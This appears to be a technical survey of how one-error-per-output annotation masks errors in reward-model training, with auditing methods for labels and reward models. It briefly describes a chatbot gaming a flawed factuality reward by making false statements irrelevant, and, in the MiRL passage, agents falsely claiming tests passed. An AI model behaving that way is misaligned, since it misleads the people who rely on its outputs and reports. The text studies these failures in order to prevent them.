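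Annotators highlighted each faulty stretch of text and gave it only one error type. If several applied, they chose the one that came first in a written order: irrelevant, repetitive, contradicted by the passages, unverifiable, incoherent. They were told to ignore a wrong fact in an irrelevant stretch. The researchers later grouped incoherence with irrelevance, even though the two were at opposite ends of this order, but incoherence made up only about 1% of the errors. Annotators labeled completeness separately for the whole answer, so they could record missing information whatever other errors they had marked, and they judged 75% of the answers incomplete.

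Relevance errors made up 76% of the highlighted errors, and factual errors made up 24%. Wu and colleagues note that annotators looked for factual errors only where there was no relevance error, so the 24% is a minimum. If a quarter of the passages marked as relevance errors also contained a factual error, factual errors would make up 36% of all errors.

The agreement figures are raw percentages from 300 answers that two annotators each labelled. They don't account for chance agreement, and exact agreement on where an error began and ended was low. The figures also don't measure how many factual errors the rule hid, because if both annotators ignore a wrong fact in an irrelevant sentence, they count as agreeing that the sentence has no factual error.

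Each error type has its own reward model. The relevance and factuality models give +1 to text without their type of error and −1 to text with it. The completeness model learns from pairs of answers and gives each answer a score. The chatbot is trained on the weighted sum of the three models' rewards.

Wu and colleagues saw that the priority rule could mislead the factuality model, so they excluded sentences that had only a relevance label from its training "to avoid false negatives". That left 1,600 sentences with a factual error and 3,411 without one. This exclusion is an early example of treating an unchosen label as unknown rather than absent.

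If the factuality model had learned to treat irrelevant sentences as accurate, the chatbot could have raised its score by making its false statements irrelevant. A short sentence that is relevant but false gets +0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for factuality, a total of −0.2. A short sentence that is both irrelevant and false should get −0.3 − 0.5 = −0.8, but with that factuality model it would get −0.3 + 0.5 = +0.2.

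Annotators judged the method's answers better than those of a chatbot trained on overall preferences in 30.5% of cases and worse in 24.5%, with ties in the rest. Its answers were more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. Annotators also found fewer relevance and factual errors in them. However, the evaluation used the same priority rule as the training data. Annotators didn't check irrelevant text for wrong facts, and the researchers left text with only a relevance error out of the factual error rate. A wrong fact in an irrelevant sentence could therefore go unrecorded in both the training labels and the evaluation.

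The results support separate rewards for different errors, but the paper doesn't test how much harm the priority rule did or how much of that harm the omission prevented. Testing this would have required annotators to check the irrelevant text for factual errors too, or at least a second factuality model trained with the omitted sentences marked as accurate.

In another experiment in the paper, the researchers removed the penalty for some types of error entirely. Without the factuality reward, the share of sentences with no predicted factual error fell from 82.5% to 64.0%, below the chatbot's 73.5% before reinforcement learning. Without the relevance reward, the answers became about three-quarters longer and copied a lot of text from the passages. Masking removes a penalty from only some answers, so its effect should be smaller.

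In the same experiments, raising the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4 reduced the share of sentences the factuality model judged error-free, from 86% to 76%. The researchers think the chatbot got more facts wrong because it wrote shorter answers and drew less on the passages. If each output had only one error label, a developer who saw factual errors rise after improving relevance couldn't tell whether the change had caused new errors or revealed ones that the labels had missed.

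### Does the reward model need categories?

Some evidence suggests that a reward model can do almost as well without error categories. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (Pala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) introduces PathFinder-PRM, a process reward model for maths. The model first predicts whether a step has a maths error, such as a wrong calculation, and whether it has a consistency error, such as a contradiction of an earlier step. It then uses both predictions to estimate the step's reward, which also depends on whether the step helps to solve the problem.

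Two simpler versions were trained for comparison. One first predicts only whether a step contains any error, then estimates the reward. The other estimates the reward without predicting errors.

| Version | PRMBench | ProcessBench | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two error categories, then the reward | 67.7 | 69.5 | 48.3 |
| Any error, then the reward | 67.3 | 67.0 | 45.4 |
| The reward alone | 64.9 | 67.6 | 45.5 |

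PRMBench tests whether a model can detect subtle errors of many kinds. Merging the error categories lowered the score by only 0.4 points, while merging error detection with reward estimation lowered it by 2.8. By this measure, detecting errors as a separate step matters much more than sorting them into categories.

The other tests are less favourable to merging. On ProcessBench, the version without categories scored 2.5 points lower than the full model and did worse on all four sets of problems. It also scored 2.9 points lower when used to guide a search for solutions, but almost all of that loss came from two small competition sets. The search got four answers right instead of six on the 30 problems of AIME24, and 21 instead of 25 on the 40 problems of AMC23. On the larger MATH test, the version without categories did slightly better than the full model. The categories probably help, but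 the search results are weak evidence of that.

In *Benchmarking Multimodal CoT Reward Model Stepwise by Visual Program*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that a model's design affects how much it can learn from separate labels. They gave each step of an answer about an image three yes/no labels, for whether it was relevant, was logical and correctly recognized things in the image. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on these labels raised its average accuracy at predicting them from 57.1% to 63.4%. A version with three attention heads and a different training objective reached 70.7% using the same labels.

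Neither experiment tests the effect of forcing a choice between error types. A step in PathFinder-PRM's data can be marked as having both a maths error and a consistency error, so the full model learns from complete labels. The merged version learns from a single label that covers both types, so neither error can mask the other.

### Why an any-error label escapes masking

A label that shows only whether an answer has any error is correct no matter how many errors the answer has. In the chatbot example, the recorded rates of 30%, 14% and 22.4% add up to 66.4%, the share of answers with at least one error. Changing the order of priority would change the three rates but not their sum. A team with one-label data can therefore merge the categories and train on "error" or "no error" without any false negatives from the priority rule.

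With the merged label, the reward model can no longer distinguish a serious error from a trivial one, or one error from three. The answer with a factual error and the answer with the two lesser errors would get the same reward, which is better than ranking them in the wrong order but worse than ranking them correctly. Fixing one of two errors would still not raise a chatbot's reward. The merged label makes the most sense when any error is a reason to reject the output, as with a step in a proof.

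An overall preference avoids masking in a different way, because an annotator who compares two whole answers can weigh all their errors. A broken table can count against an answer even if the answer also has a wrong date. Wu and colleagues told their annotators to base each preference on all the errors they could find, so the annotators didn't have to choose which error was responsible.

Annotators asked for an overall preference may still settle on the most striking difference and ignore the rest, and no change to the form would reveal this. Overall preferences also seem harder to learn. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the preference-based reward model agreed with annotators on 57.2% of pairs, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The completeness model was right on 70.9% of its pairs, although its task was narrower and its pairs came from a different procedure.

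No published experiment seems to have compared training a reward model on forced labels with training it on all the labels for the same outputs, so the reversed ranking has been calculated but not measured. The closest measurements come from image classifiers, where adding the missing labels to ImageNet's training photos raised accuracy by about one percentage point. The effect on a reward model could be larger, because a chatbot trained on its scores can learn to exploit mistakes in them, or smaller, if few outputs contain more than one error.

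### Naming one reason for a preference

Some researchers add categories to existing preferences by asking a model to infer why the annotator preferred an answer. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) did this in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* to correct a problem with repeated training. A chatbot that repeatedly generates new answers and learns from judgments of them can drift towards whichever qualities win most often and lose the others.

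Kim and colleagues took 10,000 preferences from a public dataset, UltraFeedback, and had GPT-4o infer the reasons for them. For each of five dimensions (style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness), GPT-4o chose exactly one of five features. The options for style were clarity, conciseness, format, vividness and consistency. The researchers then trained a classifier for each dimension to predict which feature a new request called for. They adjusted the predictions so that each feature stayed as common as in the original preferences, and turned the predicted features into instructions for the chatbot.

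The separate dimensions prevent some masking, as separate attributes do for software defects. An annotator can record a preference for both a clear answer and a friendly tone because these belong to different dimensions. But the annotator can choose only one reason within each dimension, so if they preferred an answer because it was both clear and concise, the record contains only one of these reasons.

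After four rounds of training, the chatbot's answers beat GPT-4's 15.2% of the time on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test that adjusts for length. The same training method without the features reached 14.2%. The win rate was 11.6% with features assigned at random and 12.5% with the classifier's unadjusted predictions. Much of the benefit therefore depended on matching the original distribution of features.

That distribution comes from the forced choices, so the method would also preserve their bias. If GPT-4o named clarity whenever an answer was both clear and concise, conciseness would seem less important than it was, and the adjustment would keep understating it in every round. Kim and colleagues don't test this, because they never let GPT-4o name more than one feature per dimension. Their results show that inferred reasons can help, but they don't show that one reason per dimension is enough.

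### Choosing what to fix by counting errors

Error labels can also change a model's behaviour without a reward model. Singh, Yadav and Blanco (2026), in *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization*, used them to improve the prompt, the written instructions a model receives with each problem. They ran a model several times on practice problems and collected its wrong answers. A stronger model then found the earliest mistake in each answer and assigned the answer to a single category, creating new categories as needed. It wrote advice, with examples, for the ten categories that had the most failures, leaving out categories whose failures all came from one problem.

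This method raised GPT-4.1-mini's average accuracy on six tests from 66.1% to 69.1%. The best competing method reached 67.7% and used almost three times as many tokens to find its prompt. The largest gain was on the logic test FOLIO, from 75.1% to 81.3%. The categories seem to have contributed, since accuracy on two sets of practice problems fell by an average of 1.4 points when the researchers skipped them and wrote advice from ten sample failures.

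Masking affects this method less than it affects a reward model. If a category is hidden in many answers, the model gets no advice about it, but it isn't taught that the error is acceptable. The exact counts also matter little, because every category in the top ten gets advice. An undercount removes a category from the prompt only if it pushes the category out of the top ten, for example from eighth to twelfth.

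Whether leaving out a category matters depends on the task. On FOLIO's practice problems, advice on the top five categories worked as well as advice on ten (79.7% and 79.5%). On AIME, five categories gave 52.8% and ten gave 53.7%, so a category near the cut-off may be worth including there.

The method counts only the earliest mistake in a solution, so it is most likely to miss errors that come late. It does catch some of them. The third item in the prompt for HMMT, a maths competition, warns against setting up the right formula and then failing to calculate the final answer. But the counts probably understate such errors, and fixing the early mistakes would reveal more of them. Singh and colleagues sorted the remaining failures again and found fewer in all, or all but one, of the six largest categories for AIME and FOLIO (the paper's text and chart caption differ). They didn't use the new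 counts to write more advice, though doing so would be an easy way to deal with errors that the first round had hidden.

*MiRL* (Tian, Khan and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this masking in a system that trains AI agents to work in a command shell. One model checks each step the agent takes. If a step is likely to lead to failure, the same model writes a corrected step and the agent continues, so an early mistake doesn't hide later ones. A second model then gives every faulty step one or more error types, or none if no type fits.

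Eight common error types covered 52.1% of 12,746 faulty steps. Tian and colleagues restarted the agent just before examples of these errors and rewarded it only if it completed the task and avoided that error. The agent's rate of false claims about tests fell from 26.7% to 8.1% according to the judge used in training, and from 29.8% to 11.7% according to another judge. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, the agent scored 6.5 points higher than one trained from the same starting points but rewarded for success alone.

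Rewarding only task completion may not be enough to prevent errors. After an agent from an earlier project was trained this way, it made only slightly fewer false claims about tests, and it printed binary files as text in 21.9% of samples, up from 4.1% before training. Tian and colleagues don't compare their labels with labels that allow only one error type per step, so it's unclear how much the extra types helped. Each training run also checks for only one type of error, so an agent that completes the task can still earn the full reward while making a different type of error.

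## Training on single labels without treating the rest as absent

A team that already has single labels can train on them without assuming that every other error was absent. Much of the relevant research uses photos, since most photos show several objects even if annotators named only one. Researchers who train robots have studied the related problem of what to infer when a person gives one reason for a preference.

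### Two separate losses

Cole, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels*, started with COCO, a collection of photos with complete labels for 80 kinds of object. They kept one randomly chosen label per training photo and trained a model to predict all the objects in a photo.

The simplest method is assume-negative training. If L is the number of categories, f_c the predicted probability of the chosen label and f_i the predicted probability of each other label, the model learns by reducing this loss:

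−(1/L) × [log f_c + Σ log(1 − f_i)]

Suppose a reward model trained with this loss correctly gives the Suez answer a 90% chance of bad formatting, but the only recorded label is "wrong fact". The formatting category then adds log(0.1) = −2.3 to the sum in brackets, which the loss negates. A wrong prediction of 10% would have added only −0.1, giving a lower loss, so training pushes the model towards the wrong prediction.

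Leaving the unchosen labels out of the loss doesn't work either if the data has no confirmed negatives. The loss would then be only −log f_c, which the model could reduce to zero by predicting every label for every photo.

Cole and colleagues compared several ways to train on single labels without treating the other labels as absent. They scored the models out of 100 on mean average precision, which measures how consistently a model ranks photos that contain an object above photos that don't, averaged over all categories.

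| Labels for each photo | Treatment of the other labels | Score on COCO |
|---|---|---|
| All | Not needed | 75.8 |
| One object, and every object that is absent | Left out | 70.5 |
| One object | Absent | 64.1 |
| One object | Absent, but with 1/79 of the weight | 64.8 |
| One object | 5% likely to be present (label smoothing) | 66.9 |
| One object | Unknown, but the average number of predicted objects must be about right | 63.3 |
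| One object | Estimated during training, with the same limit on the average (ROLE) | 66.3 |

The model in the second row never learned from the discarded labels but had no false ones, so its 5.3-point drop comes from the missing positives. Treating those positives as absent lowered performance by another 6.4 points.

Training only the last layer of the network first, and then the whole network, can recover much of the second loss. The researchers got 69.2 with label smoothing and 69.0 with ROLE this way. They don't report a score for the model with full labels trained the same way, so the remaining gap could be larger than it looks.

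The first loss is harder to recover, and it grows with the number of labels per item. In CUB, a collection of bird photos, each has more than 30 attributes on average. Training with full labels gave a score of 32.1, one positive with all the true negatives gave 21.3, and assume-negative training gave 19.1, so removing every false negative would have recovered only 2.2 of the 13 points lost. Long agent runs with six or seven failures each may have a similar problem, because a single label omits most of the failures.

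### Some blanks are real negatives

Error labels have an advantage over photo labels if annotators followed a written priority rule. Under the rule in the chatbot example (factual error, then missed instruction, then bad style), each label also provides information about the errors above it in the order:

| Recorded label | Factual error | Missed instruction | Bad style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | Present | Unknown | Unknown |
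| Missed instruction | Absent | Present | Unknown |
| Bad style | Absent | Absent | Present |
| No error | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The team can train on the known entries and leave out the unknown ones, as Wu and colleagues did for factual errors in irrelevant text. With the error rates in that example, the style entry is known for 56% of answers. The reward model would learn about style from those answers and apply what it learned to the rest.

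This doesn't work as well if annotators picked the error that stood out most to them. Any error type they left unmarked on a faulty answer may or may not be present, so only the answers with no errors provide confirmed negatives.

Ignoring the unknown entries can also waste useful information. Cole and colleagues trained a model on one present and one absent object per photo, ignoring the other 78 categories, and it scored 59.7. Assume-negative training did better because almost all of its assumptions were right. On average, a COCO photo contains at most about three of the 80 kinds of object, so only about 2 of the 79 categories assumed absent are present.

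Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Single Positive Multi-label Classification with Generalized Robust Loss*, give a formula for the chance that an unchosen label is really present. If p is the chance that the label applies, and a is the chance that annotators record it when it does, the result is:

(1 − a)p / (1 − ap)

In the chatbot example, 40% of answers have bad style, and the form records 56% of those cases. The formula gives (0.44 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.56 × 0.4) = 23%, which is the share of answers not marked for bad style that actually have it. Blanks are therefore much less reliable here than in COCO.

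The 23% figure is correct on average but wrong for every individual answer. The formula assumes that annotators are equally likely to record bad style wherever it occurs, but under the priority rule they always record it when there is no higher-ranked error and never record it when there is one. The chance of unrecorded bad style is therefore 40% if an answer has a higher-ranked label and zero if it has no label. A team that knows the rule should use these two numbers as training targets instead of the average.

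Each error also needs its own rate. *Can Class-Priors Help Single-Positive Multi-Label Learning?* criticises earlier methods for assuming that all categories are equally common, and instead estimates each category's frequency.

### When annotators choose the most noticeable label

Cole and colleagues acknowledge that real annotators don't choose labels at random and may, for example, overlook small objects. *Understanding Label Bias in Single Positive Multi-Label Learning* (Arroyo, Perona and Cole, 2023) tests what happens when an object's chance of getting the label is proportional to its size in the photo. With only the last layer of the network trained, assume-negative training scored 57.0, down from 62.3 with random labels. The best method fell from 70.7 to 61.2, which cut its lead over assume-negative training from 8.4 points to 4.2, and label smoothing no longer helped.

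Averaged over four training methods, the score fell by 7.3 points when annotators favoured large objects but by only 1.4 when they favoured objects near the centre. The methods ranked in roughly the same order, so tests with randomly chosen labels are a reasonable way to choose a method, though they overestimate how well it will work.

In *Seeing Beyond the Obvious*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a stricter version in which the largest object always gets the label. A model trained on full labels scored 79.2 on COCO, while assume-negative training scored 46.1. The researchers' own method, the best of those tested, scored 58.4, recovering about 12 of the 33 points lost.

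The gap remains partly because the unlabelled objects look different from the labelled ones. A handbag gets the label only if it is the largest object in the photo, so a model that learns from such photos may not recognise a small handbag on someone's arm. *One Coin Has Two Sides* proves that learning from the most noticeable labels is harder than learning from random ones because some of this bias can't be removed. It also finds that noticeable examples are more typical of their category, which makes them a useful reference for finding the unlabelled objects.

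Error labels could have the same problem if annotators record only the most serious error in each answer. The recorded formatting errors would then include unreadable tables, but few slightly misaligned tables from answers that also give a wrong date. Ranking errors by category instead of severity avoids part of this problem, because annotators then record both slight and severe formatting errors whenever an answer has no higher-ranked error.

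In *Rethinking Crowdsourcing Annotation* (2021), a model learned faster and performed better with labels for noticeable objects than with random ones. But the model was trained on 40% of all the labels, including confirmed negatives, and an algorithm had chosen the noticeable ones. A bias toward noticeable objects may therefore be most harmful when each item has only one label and the model has to infer the rest.

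### Filling in the blanks with another model

Some newer methods use a second model to estimate the missing labels. *More Reliable Pseudo-labels, Better Performance* (Tran, Vo and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a description. The method runs CLIP on the whole photo and several overlapping parts of it, then marks each unchosen label as probably present, probably absent or undecided. It repeats this in every round of training with slightly different parts, so early mistakes can be corrected. The training loss gives an estimated label less influence than one from an annotator.

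Jin and colleagues combine CLIP with the model they are training. At the end of each round, the model selects the most likely unlabelled object in each photo, and CLIP checks the selection. The method uses the accepted selections to build a second representation of, say, a handbag, alongside the one based on labelled handbags. If a photo matches the second representation but not the first, the method raises the target probability for "handbag".

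Only 16.8% of the extra labels found this way were correct, compared with 1.5% of labels picked at random. Treating the extra labels as facts would still have replaced many false negatives with false positives. A team could also ask an LLM judge which other errors an answer might contain, but should be equally cautious with its guesses until people have checked a sample.

### Asking which reason mattered most

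A different approach is to treat the single answer as a choice among several valid reasons. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, did this to learn how people want a driverless car to drive. People watched two short simulated drives, chose the one they preferred, and answered a "feature query" by naming the feature most responsible for their preference. The seven possible features included speed, distance to other cars and position in the lane.

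The method assumes that a person's reward for a drive is a weighted sum of its features. A feature's contribution to a preference, d, is its weight multiplied by how much the two drives differ on it. The probability that the person names feature i is:

e^(βdᵢ) / (sum of e^(βd) over all features)

The number β measures how reliably people name the largest contribution. If β is 0, they answer at random, and when β is large, they almost always name the largest.

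Suppose three features contribute 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2 to a preference, and β is 2.5. The person names the first feature with probability 0.57, the second with 0.35 and the third with 0.08. So someone who names the first could easily care almost as much about the second.

The answer is still weak evidence against the second feature. The person would name the first feature with probability 0.82 if the second contributed nothing, compared with 0.57 if it contributed 0.8. A learner that initially assigned these two cases equal probability would lower the probability of a 0.8 contribution from 50% to 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.82) = 41%. Assume-negative training would treat the same answer as proof that the second feature didn't matter.

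In simulations with 20 different sets of true preferences, the learner found the right weights faster when it asked both questions than when it asked only for a preference. This held even when the simulated people made mistakes.

In a pilot study with a few people, the extra question also seemed to make their preferences more reliable. The estimated β for preferences was 5.65 with the feature query and 1.6 without it. At those values, a person comparing two drives whose rewards differ by 0.5 would choose the better one 94% of the time with the query and 69% without it. However, the algorithm had picked different pairs of drives for the two conditions, and the pairs shown with a feature query differed in fewer ways, which could have made them easier to compare.

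Basu and colleagues then let the simulated people answer "I don't know" when all the features had similar probabilities. For one set of preferences, this raised the probability the learner gave the true weights after 40 questions from 0.012 to 0.016. When the learner also accounted for likely skips when choosing questions, the probability fell to 0.003. The researchers hadn't expected the drop and suspect that their method for choosing questions, which is based only on information, interacts badly with the option to skip.

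This option doesn't help with an ordinary tie. If two features contribute 1.0 each and a third contributes 0.2, the probabilities are 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. Because the three probabilities are far from equal, the researchers' rule still requires the person to name one of the two tied features, even though answering "both" would be more informative.

Ten students then tried the real system, answering 20 questions of each kind. In new situations, they preferred the drive based on the two-part questions 74% of the time. This supports asking for a reason, but each two-part question also collected more information, and no one could give more than one reason.

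### When the unmentioned reasons really don't matter

Omitting a reason means more when people can name as many reasons as they like than when they must pick one. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a person who describes the features behind a choice doesn't care about the features they leave out, at least for that choice.

The method uses this assumption to create new training examples. Suppose someone prefers one mushroom to another because of its colour and shape, and doesn't mention weight. The method swaps the two mushrooms' weights and assumes that the preference stays the same. If four unmentioned features differ between the mushrooms, it can make up to 2⁴ − 1 = 15 extra comparisons from one answer.

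The researchers combined this with separate questions about which mushroom was better on each feature. In simulations, the combination needed fewer examples than preferences alone, and the advantage was greatest when only one of the six features mattered. It also worked on a flight-booking task in which people wrote descriptions and GPT-4 converted them into lists of relevant features.

Another 36 people, in three groups of 12, answered questions about mushrooms. Those who described the important features didn't report more frustration or take significantly longer than those who only chose a mushroom. The groups were too small to rule out a modest difference. The researchers had also given participants a scoring rule, so participants knew exactly which features mattered, and annotators often don't.

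Swapping unmentioned features between answers would be risky with a one-label form. Suppose an annotator prefers answer A to answer B because A has the right date, a neat table and a source, which contribute 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 to the preference. The form allows only one reason, so the annotator records the date. If the developer then swaps the other two features, B gains the table and the source and becomes better than A by 0.8 + 0.6 − 1.0 = 0.4, but the training data would still list A as the preferred answer.

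### Mistakes about the available answers

A learner needs to know which answers a person could have given. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts without noticing a cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices. The robot has misspecified the choice set, the options the shopper actually considered.

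The researchers simulated people who showed a robot the best route they could through a small grid containing lava and a goal. The robot inferred what they wanted, sometimes using a wrong list of the available routes. Regret measures how much worse the robot did than it would have with the right list, so negative regret means the wrong list helped.

| Mistake in the robot's list | Could the person choose the best option? | Average regret |
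|---|---|---|
| Some options missing | Yes | 0.04 |
| Extra options | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing and some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Extra options | No | 0.228 |
| Some missing and some extra | No | 2.059 |

The first two results mirror each other because swapping the person's list with the robot's turns one mistake into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that if each mistake is as likely as its reverse and the person would make the same choice from either list, the average regret is zero, although individual mistakes can still do harm.

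In the last row, the person's choice can be the worst option on the robot's list, which leads the robot to infer the opposite of what the person wants. A few such cases account for much of this row's high average regret, and the median regret was zero for every type of mistake. Each row covers only 24 simulated cases, with mostly random lists, so the order of the rows matters more than the exact numbers.

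Assume-negative training on one-label data makes the mistake in the fourth row. The best description of the Suez answer is all three errors. The annotator couldn't choose that option, but the training method treats the single label as if the annotator had considered it and rejected it. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a larger choice set when in doubt, but that would not help here because the mistake is assuming options the annotator didn't have. Unlike a robot watching a shopper, a developer knows which options the form allowed and can include that in the model.

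When a taxonomy changes, it is easy to lose track of which categories annotators could choose from. Suppose an old taxonomy had no category for a missing source, so annotators chose "bad formatting" instead. If the team later adds "missing source" and trains on the old labels as if that category had always been available, the reward model will learn that those answers had sources. Storing the taxonomy version with each label prevents this.

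### What single labels can't reveal

The repairs all depend on information from outside the single labels. ROLE, for example, needs the average number of objects per photo, which Cole and colleagues calculated from the complete labels. They also used fully labelled photos to choose the best version of each model, as did Jin and colleagues.

Statisticians have known for decades that this isn't just a weakness of particular methods. Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, considered animals that could die of several causes. A researcher records only each animal's age at death and the cause, and wants to find out how long the animals would have lived if only one of the causes had existed.

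Tsiatis proved that a model with independent causes can reproduce any such data exactly, even if the real causes depend on each other, so a perfect fit is not evidence of independence. In his two-cause example, the true chance of surviving to age 10 with only the first cause present is 37%, but at one of the levels of dependence he considered, an error-free calculation that assumes independence gives 14%.

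A priority rule has the same effect as an early death, because it stops the record at the first error. Suppose a team knows only the recorded rates from the chatbot example, 30% for factual errors and 14% for missed instructions. All of these situations would produce exactly the same records:

| Share of inaccurate answers that also miss an instruction | True rate of missed instructions |
|---|---|
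| None | 14% |
| 20%, as if the errors were independent | 20% |
| Half | 29% |
| All | 44% |

The true rate could be anywhere from 14% to 44%, no matter how many single labels the team collects. Engineers face the same problem with a machine that can fail in two ways. In *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, Bedford and Meilijson discuss similar bounds on how long each part would last on its own.

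If annotators choose labels by habit instead of a written rule, their habits are another unknown. Cole and colleagues also point out that single labels don't directly show which objects occur together, information that many other methods for filling in missing labels rely on.

Extra assumptions can get around the limit. For two common families of survival models, Heckman and Honoré (1989), in *The identifiability of the competing risks model*, found conditions under which other measured characteristics of each case make the answer recoverable. The text of an answer can similarly help a reward model, which may learn to recognise a missed instruction in accurate answers and then find it in inaccurate ones. But this assumes that missed instructions look the same in both, which the single labels can't confirm. Such an assumption can fail, as the hidden handbags show.

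A small fully labelled sample provides the missing information directly. Suppose the team takes 200 random answers with the factual label and asks annotators to check them for missed instructions. If 100 of them have missed instructions, the share is about 50%, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points. The true rate of missed instructions is then 14% + 0.5 × 30% = 29%, give or take about 2 points. Without the sample, the team would know only that the rate was between 14% and 44%.

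Sampling is more efficient if the team draws from the answers with unknown entries. If it drew 200 from all its answers, only about 60 would have a factual error, and the margin would be about 4 points. The team should still check some of the other answers, in case annotators overlooked errors or didn't follow the rule. If there was no written rule, each sampled answer needs both its original single label and its full set of errors. Guerdan and colleagues used this kind of data to estimate their forced-choice matrix.

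For training, the team could replace the "absent" label for missed instructions on each inaccurate answer with a 50% probability. It could also use the 200 answers to test whether the reward model detects missed instructions in inaccurate text, and train it on them if it doesn't. The team would need a larger sample or a targeted search for rare errors, since an error in 1% of these answers would appear only about twice among the 200.

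The estimate applies only to the chatbot that wrote the answers. Training changes which errors it makes and how often they occur together, so the team would need a new sample for the next version.

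## Testing a labelling scheme and the reward model trained on it

Checking a sample of 200 answers labelled as factual errors can show how often such answers also missed an instruction. A team deciding whether to keep its labelling form needs the same kind of figure for every category. It also needs to know whether the missing labels affected the reward model, and whether that made the chatbot worse.

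### Auditing the labels

The team first draws a random sample of outputs it has already labelled, including those labelled "no error". The sample is random because a collection of interesting failures would give the wrong error rates. *ARCHER* (Dixit, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses a random sample to estimate how common each error is, and a separate sample, chosen to cover different kinds of run, to study how runs fail.

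Annotators then answer yes or no for every category, without seeing the original label. This takes longer than the one-label form, but they do it only for the sample.

Suppose the sample contains 500 of the chatbot's answers and exactly matches the earlier rates: 30% have a factual error, 20% miss an instruction and 40% have bad style, independently of each other. Annotators will then find 94 answers with exactly two errors and 12 with all three.

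The next step is to count how often each pair of errors occurs together. Here, 30 answers have both a factual error and a missed instruction, the number expected if the two errors were independent. Chance could easily produce a count from 22 to 38. If the count were 50, the errors would clearly tend to occur together, and half of the missed instructions would be masked instead of 30%.

A program can now apply the form's priority rule to the full labels, and then apply the reverse order to the same labels:

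| Error | Answers with the error | Labels with factual errors first | Share masked | Labels with style first | Share masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 150 | 150 | 0% | 72 | 52% |
| Missed instruction | 100 | 70 | 30% | 60 | 40% |
| Bad style | 200 | 112 | 44% | 200 | 0% |

The most common label, and so probably the developer's first repair, depends on the rule.

The team should also compare the first rule's predictions with the labels that annotators originally gave. If annotators had given the style label to only 90 answers instead of the predicted 112, the priority rule couldn't explain the other 22. Annotators may have overlooked the bad style or not followed the rule, and a new form might not fix either problem.

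With 500 answers, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points for the share of missed instructions that the rule masks, and 7 for the share of bad style. With 100 answers, the margin for missed instructions would be about 20 points. If only five of the 500 answers had a particular type of error and the rule masked two of them, the true masked share could be anywhere from 5% to 85%.

Before it sees the results, the team should decide how much masking it will accept. If the limit is 10%, the results in the example justify changing the form, because even the low ends of the ranges, 21% and 37%, are above it. If the rule had masked only 3 of the 100 missed instructions, the range would be about 1% to 9%, and the team could keep the form. These limits matter most for training. A team that uses the labels only to choose repairs can instead check whether the most common category changes under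 another reasonable rule.

### Adding the same fault to two answers

A reward model trained on labels with many gaps may still have learned to recognise bad style everywhere. To find out, the team can make four versions of one answer: a correct and well-written one, a correct one with bad style, a well-written one with a wrong date, and one with both faults.

With the earlier penalties of 3 points for a factual error and 2 for bad style, a reward model that counts every error scores these versions 0, −2, −3 and −5. The style fault lowers the score by 2 points each time. A model that has learned the form's rule scores them 0, −2, −3 and −3, so the style fault doesn't lower the score once the date is wrong.

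A shrinking penalty can have other causes, though. The reward model's scores may level off for bad answers, so that any further fault makes little difference. To separate the two explanations, the team needs an answer that scores just as badly because of a fault that can't mask bad style. Wu and colleagues' form had such a fault, because annotators recorded missing information separately from the errors in the priority order. If missing information also costs 3 points, the results might look like this:

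| Reward model | Style fault added to a clean answer | Added to an answer with a factual error | Added to an incomplete answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts every error | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Has learned the form's rule | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Levels off for bad answers | −2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

If the form has no separate field like this, the team can train a second reward model on the same data without the style labels that the rule made unknown. Levelling off should affect both models, while the form's rule should affect only the first.

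A third possibility is that people really do mind bad style less when the facts are wrong. A reward model trained on overall preferences would be right to learn this, so the team should have annotators judge the four versions too. A model can also recognise a fault without penalising it enough. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes two cases in which an AI judge named a student's key error but still gave the solution too many marks. If the reward model predicts each category separately, the team should check the style prediction as well as the total.

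Small differences in a reward model's scores may not reflect differences in quality. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) proves that a reward model can rank every better answer above every worse one and still give different scores to equally good answers. The team therefore needs to know how much the scores move when nothing important changes.

*DynaCF* (2026) gives a way to measure this. It measures the score gap between a preferred answer and a rejected one, rewrites only surface features of the preferred answer, and measures the gap again. A fall from 1.5 to 0.3 is a change of 1.2, and a gap below zero means the preference has flipped. *DynaCF* treats formatting as a surface feature that shouldn't affect the score, so a team that penalises bad formatting should use harmless rewording for its baseline instead.

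### Making the matched answers

Writing hundreds of these sets by hand would be slow, so researchers often use a language model. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) prompts a model to make one attribute of an answer worse while changing as little else as possible. The paper describes the rewritten answers as only approximations of a perfectly matched answer.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, cancel many of the unwanted changes by rewriting each answer twice. For example, a language model makes a well-written answer badly written, then makes the result well written again. They compare the scores of the two rewrites and ignore the original. If the language model fixes typos whenever it rewrites something, both rewrites have the corrections, so the corrections don't affect the comparison.

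This won't help if the language model also corrects the wrong date. Both rewrites would then be accurate, so the team would mistakenly measure the style penalty in accurate answers. Reber and colleagues also assume that the accidental changes don't alter the effect of the attribute under study, but correcting the date could alter it. Someone has to check that both texts still contain the factual error.

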